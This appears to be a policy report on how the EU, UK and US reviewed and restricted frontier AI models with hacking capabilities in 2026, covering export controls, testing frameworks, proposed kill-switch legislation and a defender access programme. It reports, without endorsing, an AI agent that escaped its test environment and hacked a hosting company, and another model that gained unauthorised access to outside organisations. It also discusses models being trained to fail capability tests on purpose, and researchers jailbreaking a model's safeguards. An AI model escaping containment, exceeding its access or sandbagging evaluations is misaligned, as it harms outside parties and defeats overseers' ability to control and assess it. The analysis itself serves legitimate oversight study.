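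The second exception could matter a lot in cybersecurity, where few organisations can build a test as hard as Zero Energy. Most leading external evaluators are also based outside the EU, as the European Commission acknowledges in its Action Plan. The Commission therefore intends to propose criteria for who counts as a qualified evaluator. Strict criteria would keep out weak evaluators, but could also let more developers say they had found nobody suitable.

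The Commission also plans to invite bids to set up an EU evaluation capacity for AI models in 2027. The new evaluator's work must include cybersecurity. It would test models' capabilities, check whether developers' safeguards work and warn of emerging risks, including in biotechnology.

This capacity will not be a *conformity assessment body*, which certifies under EU law that a product meets the rules. A developer could therefore show the capacity's results to the AI Office as evidence, but not as a certificate. The Commission describes the capacity as "a European choice" for outside evaluations, which suggests that developers may still use another evaluator.

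The evaluation capacity would help developers comply and help the AI Office supervise them. Sharing experts makes sense when there are so few, but the evaluators may hesitate to report damaging findings about a developer whose cooperation they will need again. The Commission could reduce this problem by paying for the evaluations itself and requiring the evaluators to send their findings to the AI Office and the developer at the same time.

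### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can first demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model under Article 92.

The AI Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

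Developers cannot avoid the rules by being based elsewhere or staying silent. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing an information request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to The Next Web.

The power to demand access addresses the Commission's difficulty in obtaining Mythos. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests. The approaching date may have contributed to that decision, though Anthropic had its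 own reasons to want European defenders to use the model.

A legal right to access a model is useful only if the office that holds it can test the model. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those 40 people have to cover every developer and every kind of systemic risk, which helps explain why the Commission relies on outside evaluators. The Commission also prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss problems before officials use any formal power.

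The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

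dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These topics closely match those of the August requests, so these may be the same requests rather than a second round.

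These incidents also raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which favours the companies. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from "development" as well as from sale and use.

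The Commission could argue that an agent loose on another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The companies could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" covers only planned trials, not accidents. This narrower reading would leave a large gap, because a model is most dangerous to outsiders when its developer is testing it with the safeguards off. It would also weaken the Commission's case for demanding access to a model before release. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting the Commission's questions to the two companies. All known uses of the new powers are requests for information, the lowest step.

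### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It depends on commitments that developers have made since the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

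The voluntary system has produced some of the best public evidence on AI and hacking. Developers who trust an evaluator may offer more than a law could easily specify, such as a version of the model without safeguards, early checkpoints and engineers' help when something breaks. A company that hands over a model under threat of a fine has less reason to help the tests succeed.

However, the developer also decides which model to offer, when and for how long, and the companies with the weakest safeguards may be the least willing to take part. Open-weight models are a partial exception because AISI can download them without permission, but only once they are available to everyone else. AISI's findings also have no automatic legal effect. When the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC could warn organisations to prepare, but neither it nor AISI could have ordered OpenAI to hold back a release.

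### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the review of frontier models. They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

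Section 3(a) requires the departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War.

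NIST advises on how to build the process but has no stated part in deciding which models are covered, even though it is the agency with the most experience of publishing technical standards and its own centre already tests AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency, the NSA, leads the evaluation of commercial AI. The NSA knows more than most about how skilled attackers work, and it can compare a model's methods with secret ones. But its job also includes breaking into foreign systems, so it may have an interest in a model's offensive uses as well as its risks.

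The wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. The phrase "such a determination" comes after a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold or to decisions on individual models. IAPS takes the second view, that the departments set the threshold together and the director then applies it. In either case, the NSA helps design the test and has the final say on the result.

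The voluntary framework in Section 3(b) has three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose those *trusted partners*, the organisations that receive the model before its general release.

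The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, not at the public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government's access can begin as early as 30 January. The order sets no minimum time between the partner release and the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the order's terms. The order does not specify how to count the days if a developer releases its model to the public without a partner stage.

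Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A developer can therefore ignore the framework without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3, so the administration keeps its other powers, including the export controls it has used on Anthropic's models. Under section 5, the order creates no legal rights against the government, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge a designation in court.

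The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. The order also provides no new money. If the scheme succeeds, federal systems will hold sensitive details of many companies' best models, which would make those systems an attractive target for spies.

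Before the order, NIST already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting. The order allows more companies to take part and adds the NSA's expertise, but does not address public reporting. Congress could go further, and one bill before it, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require pre-deployment evaluation for certain models.

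California and New York have already imposed their own duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar duties but a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to hand over a model for government testing. Both laws rely on disclosure, with fines for companies that fail to publish or report.

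### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The order requires the government to classify only the benchmarking process in section 3(a), and nothing in section 3(b) requires it to keep the framework secret.

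Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of frontier models the scheme covers.

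In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026).

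The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the framework remains secret.

### Should the test be secret?

Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, and familiarity with old tasks may already have raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench. A developer could also train a model to fail the public tasks that would make it a covered frontier model, while leaving its other hacking skills intact. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of training harder.

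Publishing a good test may also be dangerous. If the test uses unpatched flaws, or methods the NSA has seen foreign intelligence services use, publishing it would help attackers and reveal what the agency knows. Even an exact threshold could be sensitive, since it would show which abilities the NSA considers hard to defend against.

Yet outsiders cannot correct a test they cannot see. AISI disclosed the router mistake in Zero Energy, so readers could give the result less weight. If the NSA's benchmark contains a similar mistake, only people with clearance can find it, and they may work for the NSA themselves. The mistake might lead the government to restrict a harmless model or pass a dangerous one.

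Secrecy also makes it harder to show that officials treat companies equally. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has used regulation to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. No one has shown this has happened under the framework. But without a published rule, a company that suspected such treatment would have no standard to compare it with, and an honest official could not publicly rebut the accusation.

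Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some criteria and courts or outside experts can later examine the records. The comparison is only partly fair, because publishing an AI test could allow models to be trained to pass it or help someone cause harm, and publishing a drug trial's design carries neither risk. It therefore supports disclosing the government's procedure much more than disclosing the tests themselves.

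The government could keep the test tasks secret while publishing who may take part, how long a review lasts, which officials see the model and how a developer can dispute the result. Examination boards similarly keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals process. The risk that developers will train models for the test justifies hiding only the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold.

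Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar compromise, modeled on export controls for computer hardware. Under those controls, the government uses public measures, such as processor speed, to decide which products need a closer look. For AI, officials could keep the benchmark classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, and update it as models change.

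A small developer could then tell whether to expect a review without asking the NSA. If the screen used only computing power, it would miss some efficient but dangerous models, so the government would still need a way to require a review of a model below the threshold, as the Commission can in the EU. A screen that was slightly too broad would do less harm, since the classified test would clear the models that weren't dangerous.

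### Outside assessors

Publishing the procedure would not show whether the secret test works. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. The objection is a little weaker if IAPS is right that several departments set the threshold together. But those departments depend on the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so they may not be much of a check.

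Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint *federally funded research and development centers* as independent assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term research for the government. The candidates include a national security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have ties to the agencies that run the benchmarking. Their staff could examine a classified test without making it public.

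Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu bases this approach on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security and officials then decide whether to authorise it. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

These centres are attractive mainly because they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have little to gain from a lenient result. They are less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and pays for much of their work. A centre may be reluctant to tell such an important customer that its test is flawed. Centres can also have indirect links to developers. For example, Carnegie Mellon worked with Anthropic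 on the Incalmo attack toolkit, though the university's defence centre is a separate organisation.

Congress could make the assessors more independent by giving them fixed terms and the right to report disagreements to its intelligence committees. The public would still have to trust people with security clearances, but would not have to rely on one agency alone.

The Federation accepts that another stage would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The time needed depends on what the assessors do. Repeating every test on every model could use up much of a review that lasts 30 days at most. A single run may take less than a day, but evaluators also have to set up the model, repeat the runs and study what it did. A developer racing its competitors could leave the voluntary scheme if the review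 became longer.

An assessor could do most of the checking before any model arrives. A hard test takes months to build, as Zero Energy did, and during that time the assessor could work alongside the builders, looking for mistakes and trying out the scoring on older models. During the 30 days, the assessor would then need only to check that the agency had followed the agreed method, and perhaps repeat a few runs when a model scored close to the threshold.

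## Whether voluntary review in the United States works as licensing

Executive Order 14409 lets developers release a model without showing it to the government. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Critics have since argued that the United States licenses frontier models in practice.

A *licence* is permission that the law requires before someone acts, and the authority can refuse it. Under a *notification duty*, a developer must tell the authority what it is doing, as the EU's AI Act requires, but need not wait for an answer. A developer can decline or leave a *voluntary agreement* without a legal penalty.

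A voluntary scheme works as licensing if developers delay releases until the government agrees because they expect it to stop or punish them if they go ahead without its agreement. It is ordinary cooperation if they wait because government testers find flaws they missed, or because the government's involvement reassures customers. The most useful evidence for telling the two apart is what happens to a company that refuses.

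### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, and the version he signed allows 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites press reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to hold the order back. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The change greatly reduced the competitive disadvantage of volunteering, since a rival may overtake a new model within three months. But the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and no procedure for cases where officials still object on day 30.

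On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

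On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

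According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

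Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it. If the result is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials could still have worried that the next bypass would give attackers the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

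On 26 June Commerce relaxed the controls to let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often.

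Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, based on a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

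### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted assurance that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

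OpenAI complied. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI publicly described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release.

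Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that in late June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. A leading developer had therefore been able to stay outside the scheme until then, which would be impossible under a real licensing law, although officials were making it uncomfortable to stay out.

### The argument that approval is now required

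Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that these events add up to licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that no single step created such a system. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The government can block a frontier model.
2. It has blocked one.
3. Developers have seen this and now wait for approval.
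4. Approval is therefore required, even though the order calls the scheme voluntary.

**The government can block a model.** Section 3(c) of the order only weakly rebuts this claim, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and Commerce used export law. A better rebuttal is that the administration may have lacked the legal power to do so. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly stop any AI permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

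Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An analysis in Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it could work on a first reading.

It is difficult to treat the use of a model as an export, because someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress is also considering a bill to bring remote access within those controls, which suggests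 that legislators think the present law does not cover it. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians.

Commerce's best reply is that if access lets a rival copy the technology, perhaps access should count as releasing it. A rival could copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a patient engineer can work out the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be far easier at scale. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities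 through distillation, and Commerce could quote those warnings in court.

The government can block a model for weeks even if it would eventually lose in court. Its authority for the June directive was doubtful, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A developer may lose much of a model's commercial value in the time it takes to win such a case.

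The power has practical limits. A developer that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, so identity checks would weaken this threat. Export law would also do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already published.

Commerce has blocked one model, Fable 5, but it acted three days after the launch. A licensing authority decides beforehand, so the action was closer to a product recall. It looks more like licensing if, as reported, officials had asked Anthropic to pause and Anthropic had not, because other companies could reasonably conclude that refusing such a request is dangerous.

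Companies could also have drawn a narrower lesson from the June export controls. The Department of Defense had been in conflict with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power, and that allies of the administration deny any link between the conflict and the export controls. If the conflict did play a part, the controls are weaker evidence of a general rule for frontier models, though they would still give a company good reason to keep officials happy.

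**Developers now wait for approval.** The public evidence for this comes mostly from one release. OpenAI delayed general access to GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the government's request, though it would have preferred not to. This was two weeks after Anthropic lost its models. Conner calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is very likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI delayed the release because of it. According to Axios's source, OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before the controls.

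The terms on which Anthropic got its models back are better evidence. Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and Commerce kept the option of reimposing controls if the company failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic had already cooperated with government testing for nearly two years. But if a company can lose its current products when it stops cooperating on future ones, its cooperation is no longer voluntary in the usual sense.

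The law does not require approval. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and the White House official was right that no rule required OpenAI to wait. In practice, though, approval was close to a requirement in June and July 2026 for the two companies with Mythos-level models, because neither could sensibly have ignored an objection from Commerce.

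The claim that voluntary review works as licensing goes too far if it covers every frontier developer or implies a settled system. A licensing system normally has an application, a standard and a decision that the applicant can challenge. In the summer of 2026, developers instead faced requests from several offices, backed by a power of uncertain scope. The framework completed in August might have changed this, but it was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it allowed developers to share their models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

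### Was the restraint justified?

Some people defend the administration's actions against the charge of licensing by pointing to the danger. Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

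The danger posed by a model affects what should happen next, but it does not settle whether the government was licensing models, since a licence can be entirely justified. If no model were dangerous enough to hold back, the simplest remedy would be to remove the government's power to do so, but if some are, someone needs a lawful way to hold them back.

Free-market critics are sceptical of the power itself. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can track a crate of equipment by its serial number, but not a conversation with a model. The order's preamble objects to "overly burdensome regulation", the same concern that led Trump to reject the 90-day draft. To these critics, a statute would make a bad practice permanent, and defenders would wait longer for a useful model whenever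 officials hesitated.

Just Security raises the opposite concern, that the largest companies may like the arrangement because they can help design the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller rivals have neither the access nor the influence. The order also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so the government and a developer could keep one from the public indefinitely without anyone refusing a licence. The release of GPT-5.6 to handpicked customers fits this account rather well, though Anthropic's experience does not.

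Many of the critics want Congress to create proper legal authority over model releases. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer agrees that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June version arbitrary, with no formal test or agreed threshold. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them.

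Conner would accept a temporary power to restrict models if the government had to disclose its use and developers could challenge it in court, perhaps with a right for Congress to overrule the decision. Without such limits, he says, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, but the order would not prevent it.

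### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In late September 2026 the White House chose another voluntary agreement instead of legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* after a meeting with Trump. The companies promised to have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to have staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent board committee. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

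The original text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce which technical safety controls it plans and when |
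| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

It is easy to verify whether the companies have hired an auditor by December 31, but they have set no deadline for finishing the audit, and they are only aiming to hold the board meeting. None of the five commitments gives the government a say over a release. A company could meet every deadline and still launch a model that the NSA considered dangerous, so the Joint Commitment falls short of licensing. It also doesn't change Commerce's claimed power over exports.

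### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills, both introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would write into law a power to stop models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the Frontier Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI development spending would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would choose its verifier, as under the Joint Commitment, but the government could set standards for who qualifies.

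Developers would not need permission to release a model. They would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the day of release, which is close to a notification duty. The power to stop a model is in section 8, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

- The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
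- A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.
- A final order would need a written finding and would last up to 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding.
- Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it.
- The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

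Under these rules, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June. The June controls lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a provisional order, so Anthropic's customers might have waited just as long. But he would have had to explain the danger, which might have been difficult because, for cyber weapons, the bill counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". If weaker public models really could do everything in the Amazon report, the report alone would probably not have met that standard.

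The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop Commerce from restricting models as it did in June, but it may not fully do so. Commerce justified the June controls partly by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this is a separate ground from catastrophic risk. Congress would need to specify whether export law covers remote access to a model. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, which would put the California and New York laws at risk.

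The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, addresses emergencies after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps for a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

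As introduced, the two bills conflict. The Frontier Act lets only the Secretary of Commerce impose emergency restrictions, while the AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar power to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both unchanged, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the department had no authority to issue it.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the end of September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

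## Early access for defenders before general release

Developers already choose who may use their most capable models first, while Congress debates who should have the authority to stop a model's release. This practice, known as structured access, may come before a general release or replace it.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests what a model can do. Structured access, which often follows it, lets selected users apply the model to real software. Unlike a ban, structured access keeps the model available to some defenders.

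A developer can restrict access to the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or only to a version with weaker safeguards. OpenAI mostly takes the second approach, selling the ordinary model to everyone and giving vetted users a version that refuses fewer security tasks. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was similar. The second approach gives the public a useful model sooner, but anyone who finds a good jailbreak also gets some of the capabilities meant for vetted users.

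### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. It favoured those whose software many others depend on. This makes sense when access is scarce, because one patch from Apple or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of machines.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than find them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that the programme later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October Anthropic merged it with another access programme, the CVP, into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI.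 Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Outsiders can follow the results best in open-source software. By 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 projects about 1,596 flaws, and the maintainers had patched 97 of them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November by the security company VulnCheck, puts Anthropic's reported findings at 37,966, of which only 217 were marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own figures of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed patches.

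| Count | Flaws or findings | Confirmed fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, disclosed to maintainers by 22 May (Cloud Security Alliance) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Glasswing, all reported findings, 9 November (VulnCheck) | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's open-source work, 30 November (EconoTimes) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The shares differ mainly because the counts start from different totals. A raw finding may be a duplicate or a mistake, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It is less clear why confirmed fixes nearly tripled in three weeks. Maintainers may have finished a large batch, or the two counts may define a fix differently.

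Even 12% is low, and some of the reports were poor. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on many devices, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had easier ways in.

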